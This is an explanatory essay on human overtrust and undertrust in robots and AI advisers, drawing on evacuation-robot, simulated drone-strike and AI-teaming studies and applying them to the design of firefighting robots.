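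All 26 followed the robot, but Ubergizmo (2016) reports that 30 people began the experiment. Two were excluded for unrelated reasons, and two stayed in the room. If the two who stayed are counted as not following, the rate is 26 out of 28, or 93 percent. The sample is also small. All 13 people who had a bad tour followed the robot, but the true rate for such people could be as low as 79 percent (one-sided 95 percent bound). Because everyone in both groups followed, the experiment couldn't detect whether the bad tour had slightly reduced their trust.

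Robinette and colleagues then tried to make the robot seem less reliable. In one version, it stopped moving and a researcher told participants that it had broken down. Five people who saw this still followed it in the emergency, according to Computerworld. In another version, the robot pointed six people towards a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance. Larson reports in *Study shows that when emergencies hit, humans will trust robots with their lives* that two went in and two stayed beside the robot without evacuating.

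It is debatable whether following the robot in the main experiment was a mistake. The hallway was smoky and the robot was pointing to a real exit, so someone who followed it had a reasonable chance of getting out. The result is therefore better evidence that people disregarded the robot's record than that they accepted bad advice. The dark room is a much clearer case of bad advice, but it involved only six people.

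### Other explanations for the result

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016) lists explanations the researchers considered. Participants may have known they weren't in danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Young university students may also trust technology more than other people do.

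The lack of real danger does not seem to explain, by itself, why people followed a bad robot in the emergency. The objection is serious, because participants gave the emergency low scores for realism, according to Wagner's slides. But people in virtual evacuations are in no danger either, and Georgia Tech Research Institute reports that they did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. In one of those studies, *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people chose whether to use a robot's guidance in a virtual maze.

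*The Development of Overtrust* suggests the opposite explanation, that feeling in danger increases overtrust, perhaps because people shift responsibility to the robot. That is plausible, but the physical and virtual experiments differed in more than danger. A robot on a screen is probably easier to ignore than one waving its arms a few metres away.

It is harder to rule out that people followed the robot because they trusted the experimenters. A researcher had told the five people who followed the "broken" robot that it was unreliable, but they may still have reasoned that no researcher would let a robot lead them somewhere dangerous. Better evidence comes from people who don't know they are in an experiment. Wagner's slides summarise a 2017 study by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students to let it through a secure door, shortly after the students had received a security warning.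 When the robot had an excuse, 80 percent opened the door. In interviews afterwards, 15 people said they had considered that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in. Trust in the experimenters can't explain this, but the study involved no emergency and perhaps little time pressure.

*Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) repeated the surprise alarm with 112 people and a robot that offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95 percent followed it. The original result is therefore less likely to be a fluke, but the study's summary mentions no earlier mistake by the robot, so this doesn't confirm that people ignore a robot's earlier mistakes.

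The participants' accounts suggest a simpler explanation. Some said they trusted the robot because its sign identified it as an emergency guide. According to Wagner's slides, participants focused on the robot and few noticed the exit sign. If so, many of them never compared the robot's route with the marked exit, and warning them that robots make mistakes might not have helped. Pointing out the exit signs on the way in might have helped more.

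A later virtual experiment shows how much people's surroundings can matter. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner reports how many online participants followed a robot that led them all the way to an exit, and how many followed directions from a series of robots that each pointed them to the next.

| What the participant had seen | Followed one robot all the way | Followed a series of robots |
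|---|---|---|
| No mistake and no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| An earlier mistake by the robot | 60% | 19% |
| A crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Both | Under 12% | 3% |

The crowd reduced the share of people who followed a robot by more than the robot's mistake did. If the robots' route was a good one, the table also shows a good deal of underreliance. Nearly three quarters of people ignored a series of robots that had made no mistakes, even with no crowd to draw them away. A developer who read only about the 26 people in the staged fire would probably not prepare for underreliance.

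### Random advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, measures overreliance more precisely because the robot's advice was worthless by design. The 135 participants in a laboratory and 423 online each made 12 decisions about simulated drone strikes.

1. The participant saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with an ally symbol.
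2. One image reappeared without its symbol, and the participant decided whether it had shown enemies or civilian allies.
3. The robot agreed or disagreed at random.
4. The participant could keep or change the answer, and then chose whether to fire a missile.

UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* reports that the researchers first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike, and urged them to treat the simulation as real.

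When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 percent online. These figures include changes to wrong answers, which could only help. In the laboratory, of every 100 answers that the robot disagreed with, about 72.1 were correct at first and 53.8 were correct at the end, a net loss of 18.3. Participants changed 58.3 of every 100 answers, so they must have changed about 38.3 from right to wrong and about 20 from wrong to right. They therefore reversed roughly 53 percent of their correct answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones.

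By the same calculation, people in the online experiment reversed 70 percent of their correct answers and 62 percent of their wrong ones. That conflicts with the researchers' analysis, which found that people were less likely to reverse correct answers. Perhaps the published averages don't all cover the same set of decisions. The estimate of 53 percent is more believable because it fits that analysis, but it also assumes that first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot then disagreed.

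It was reasonable for participants to change their minds, given what they believed. Their confidence in their first answers averaged about 55 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. That rating was mistaken, but they had little chance to correct it because nobody told them which answers were right. The robot disagreed with them half the time, which did not clearly show that it was unreliable, because even a good robot would disagree fairly often with people who made many errors. If a participant is right 72 percent of the time and a robot 90 percent, with unrelated errors, they will disagree on about 32 percent of decisions, and on at least six of 12 decisions in about one session out of six.

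Participants also became about 16 points more confident when they kept their answer after the robot agreed, even though its agreement was random. In a real team, that extra confidence might lead someone to skip another check before firing.

The robot's physical presence had no detectable effect on people's decisions, and a robot with a humanlike face and gestures changed people's minds only slightly more often than a machine that displayed its answer as text (67.9 percent compared with 65.1). Participants had limited evidence because they saw each image only briefly, but they could take as long as they liked to decide, so heavy overreliance evidently doesn't require a deadline.

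### Does a deadline make people rely more?

The face-matching and pathology experiments described earlier found more reliance on AI under time pressure, while work on medical emergencies suggested less. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, the effect depended on the kind of help the AI offered.

The findings may be compatible if deadlines increase reliance when they limit people's view of the evidence, but decrease reliance when they limit people's time to reconsider. This is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and advice.

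Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, varied when the AI's advice arrived instead of how long people had to decide. Seventeen people in virtual reality headsets watched a drone's view in poor light and had 2.5 seconds to classify each object as a target or not. A marker around the object turned red or blue to show the AI's answer. A fast AI coloured the marker immediately and was right 78 percent of the time, while a slow one took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90 percent of the time.

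| | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Overall accuracy, calculated from these figures | 79.0% | 87.4% |
| Accuracy if people had always obeyed | 78% | 90% |

When the fast AI gave wrong advice, people were still right 50 percent of the time. They would have been right 0 percent of the time if they had followed it blindly, so Baker and colleagues' term "blind compliance" is too strong. The fast AI did mislead people more often than the slow one. The slow AI was also more reliable, so speed alone may not explain the difference. But one would expect people to follow a more reliable AI more readily, and they resisted the slow AI's errors better, so the extra second to look probably did help.

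The human participants did less well in the last two rows. With the slow AI, they caught 61 percent of its errors but went wrong on almost 10 percent of its good advice. Their ratio of c to w was about 6, but with a 90 percent accurate AI it needed to be above 9, so they would have scored better by always following its advice. With the fast AI, the ratio was only about 4, but that was just enough because the fast AI was less accurate and left more errors to catch.

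The study's description of its procedure also contradicts itself about whether the six blocks of trials alternated between two AIs or between two levels of workload. The results for teams of up to eight combine the answers of people who worked alone. In these simulated teams of eight, accuracy was 74 percent when the fast AI gave wrong advice and 100 percent when the slow one did. Baker and colleagues explain that the fast AI led people into the same errors, which a vote can't cancel out. Real teammates talk to one another, which might correct such errors or spread them.

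### Practice with the agent

Seeing the agent fail once did not reliably stop people from following it, though letting them see it fail seems the most natural remedy. In the staged fire, half the participants had watched the robot navigate badly a few minutes earlier and followed it anyway. In the virtual experiment, an earlier mistake reduced following from 75 to 60 percent. But one failure is hardly training when people get no explanation and no chance to practise responding to it.

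Instructors should plant some robot failures in drills, because practice that leaves failures to chance may not include any. If a robot's marks are right 90 percent of the time, a crew that checks ten rooms has a 35 percent chance of seeing no errors. But if half the marks in a drill are wrong, crews may learn to ignore the robot, so instructors also need to tell them how often it fails in real use. The planted failures should resemble those that crews will meet, such as a "safe" mark in a steamy room, and crews should practise the response, such as testing the floor. This takes hours away from other training but saves time during a fire if the response becomes habitual.

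### Documentation

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared practising with an agent to reading about it. Sixty people flew a simulated reconnaissance aircraft alongside one flown by a rule-based agent. They had to identify targets and weapons, and flying close enough to identify a weapon could damage the aircraft. Twenty participants first read a six-page document about how the agent made decisions and what it did well and badly, twenty played a practice round with it, and twenty did neither. Everyone then played four rounds of four minutes.

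| | Average score | Standard deviation | Quiz on the agent's behaviour (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the document | 1,287 | 140 | 1.85 |
| Practised with the agent | 1,295 | 253 | 1.84 |
| Neither | 1,275 | 236 | 1.50 |

The differences in average scores were tiny, and the differences in quiz scores weren't statistically significant, but the preparation did change how people divided the work. Both prepared groups sent the agent to identify weapons more often, which made sense because its aircraft was less vulnerable. People who had practised were more willing to let the agent run automatically, while those who had read the document controlled it more directly.

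Bowers and colleagues conclude that the document made people too cautious to reach the highest scores. This caution may be an advantage for safety. Many readers left all the dangerous work to the agent and kept their own aircraft undamaged, which typically earned about 1,300 points. Taking more risk could earn a bonus for finishing early, but many who tried lost more points through damage than they gained. Few commanders would want to risk such damage to finish early if a real person were in the aircraft.

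The study didn't measure how often people followed the agent when it was wrong, so it can't show that either method improves calibration. Participants valued information about how the agent chose its route and targets, and about its strengths and weaknesses compared with their own. Most found the formulas too complicated to use during play. Eight of the twenty readers needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read. A search robot's document should probably be one page that explains which rooms it misjudges, and the crew should do a drill soon after reading it.

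Participants also sometimes relied on the agent too little. Seven insisted on steering it from point to point and neglected their own aircraft. They often became overwhelmed and took heavy damage. A firefighter who spends her time correcting a robot that needs no correction is likewise not watching for dangers to herself, such as a collapsing ceiling.

### Showing uncertainty

A general warning that the agent makes mistakes takes almost no time, but it may not achieve much. Holbrook and colleagues' robot introduced itself as fallible, and Baker and colleagues told participants that the AI wasn't perfect. People still followed a great deal of bad advice in both experiments, though neither had a comparison group without the warning. In the experiments with rifle-mounted identification aids, however, people relied on the aids more appropriately when they knew how reliable the aids actually were.

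A display that marks doubtful advice could do better, because people can spend their time checking that advice. Suppose the robot gives 100 pieces of advice, ten of them wrong, and flags 20 as uncertain. If the flags are good, those 20 might include seven of the ten errors. The firefighter follows the other 80 without checking and gets 77 right. She checks the flagged 20, catching half the errors and wrongly overriding 5 percent of the good advice as before, and gets 15.85 right on average. Her total is 92.85 percent, compared with 90.5 percent when she checks everything.

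If a careful check takes 12 seconds, she also spends four minutes on checks instead of twenty. Checking less improves her results because each check of good advice brings a small risk of wrongly overriding it. But this only works if the flags are informative. If the robot flags 20 pieces of advice at random, they will include only two errors on average, and her total falls to 90.1 percent. Even with informative flags, if the three unflagged errors are rooms with missing floors, she will walk into all three. Developers should therefore test how many of the dangerous errors the flags catch, as well as how well they predict errors in general.

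### Delaying the advice

The results with the slow AI suggest holding advice back briefly so that people can look for themselves first. The delay was up to 1.6 of the 2.5 seconds available. For a firefighter with eight seconds to judge a floor, the same delay would take up to a fifth of her time, which may be acceptable.

A 1.6-second delay wouldn't be acceptable for an urgent warning. Someone walking at 1.2 metres per second would cover 1.9 metres in that time, which could take her over the edge of a hole. The robot should therefore give warnings immediately and delay only reassurance, since waiting a moment to hear "safe" is usually harmless. The same reasoning supports the earlier rule about which marks to check. No one appears to have tested this combination of immediate warnings and delayed reassurance. Baker and colleagues' participants would also have been more accurate overall if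 they had simply obeyed the slow AI.

### Prompts when trust looks wrong

An agent could also watch for signs of misplaced trust and respond to them. If a firefighter enters ten rooms in a row, each within a second of seeing a "safe" mark, the robot could ask her to test the next floor. Suppose such prompts raise the share of errors she catches under a deadline from 10 to 30 percent, and her wrong overrides from 2 to 4 percent. Her accuracy rises only from 89.2 to 89.4 percent, but she enters seven unsafe rooms instead of nine for every 100 marked safe. At two seconds each, 100 prompts would use more than three minutes of her air, so the robot should save them for rooms where a mistake could be fatal.

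These figures are invented, and the evidence for such prompts is thin. The agent has to infer trust from behaviour, and someone who enters quickly may be overrelying or may have already seen that the floor is sound. Baker and colleagues tried to get information that behaviour doesn't show by recording brain activity with an electrode cap. Adding these signals to the answers of simulated eight-person teams raised the teams' accuracy from about 74 to 82 percent when the fast AI gave wrong advice. They analysed the recordings after the experiment, and the participants were seated, so the method is far from a device that could work under a firefighter's helmet.

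A prompt is easier to justify when the agent detects a fault in itself. Robinette and colleagues argued that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". According to The Christian Science Monitor, the only thing they found that stopped people from following the robot was errors made during the emergency itself, and some people followed it even then. A robot that can no longer determine its position should therefore lower its arms, switch off its "guide" sign and announce that nobody should follow it. This takes a second or two and doesn't rely on people remembering a fault from earlier in the day.

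Making the robot less commanding in general would be risky. Wagner's review recommends that evacuation robots act as authority figures, because one of the biggest problems in an emergency is getting people to leave. Some people were still at their desks six hours into the evacuation after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. But authority makes wrong advice more dangerous. During the 2001 attack, public-address announcements told people to return to their desks. The review's first principle is that a robot that might increase the danger to evacuees is worse than no robot. A commanding manner is therefore acceptable only if the robot drops it as soon as it detects signs that its directions may be wrong.

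### Repairing trust after an error

Once an agent has made a mistake, people may ignore it when it is right. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, tested apologies, promises and explanations in a simulated office evacuation after a robot had taken people on a roundabout route. Apologies and promises worked when the robot made them at the moment people had to decide whether to follow it, but not straight after the mistake. Wagner's slides illustrate this with figures from 23 percent for an early message to 70 percent for a late one. According to the slides, empty messages and messages shown too briefly didn't repair trust.

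A late message takes time when people have least to spare. "This exit is closer" takes about a second to hear, while an apology and an account of how the robot fixed its camera might take five. Someone moving at 1.2 metres per second could walk 6 metres towards an exit in those five seconds.

These experiments measured whether people followed the robot again, but not whether they were right to. Designers can program a robot to say "I promise to be a better guide next time" whether or not its camera works. If the fault remains, an apology that restores trust leads people to rely too much on a robot they were right to doubt. The robot should therefore try to regain trust only after a test has confirmed the repair. It should also give people a reason they can check, such as "The other exit is blocked" when they can see that exit.
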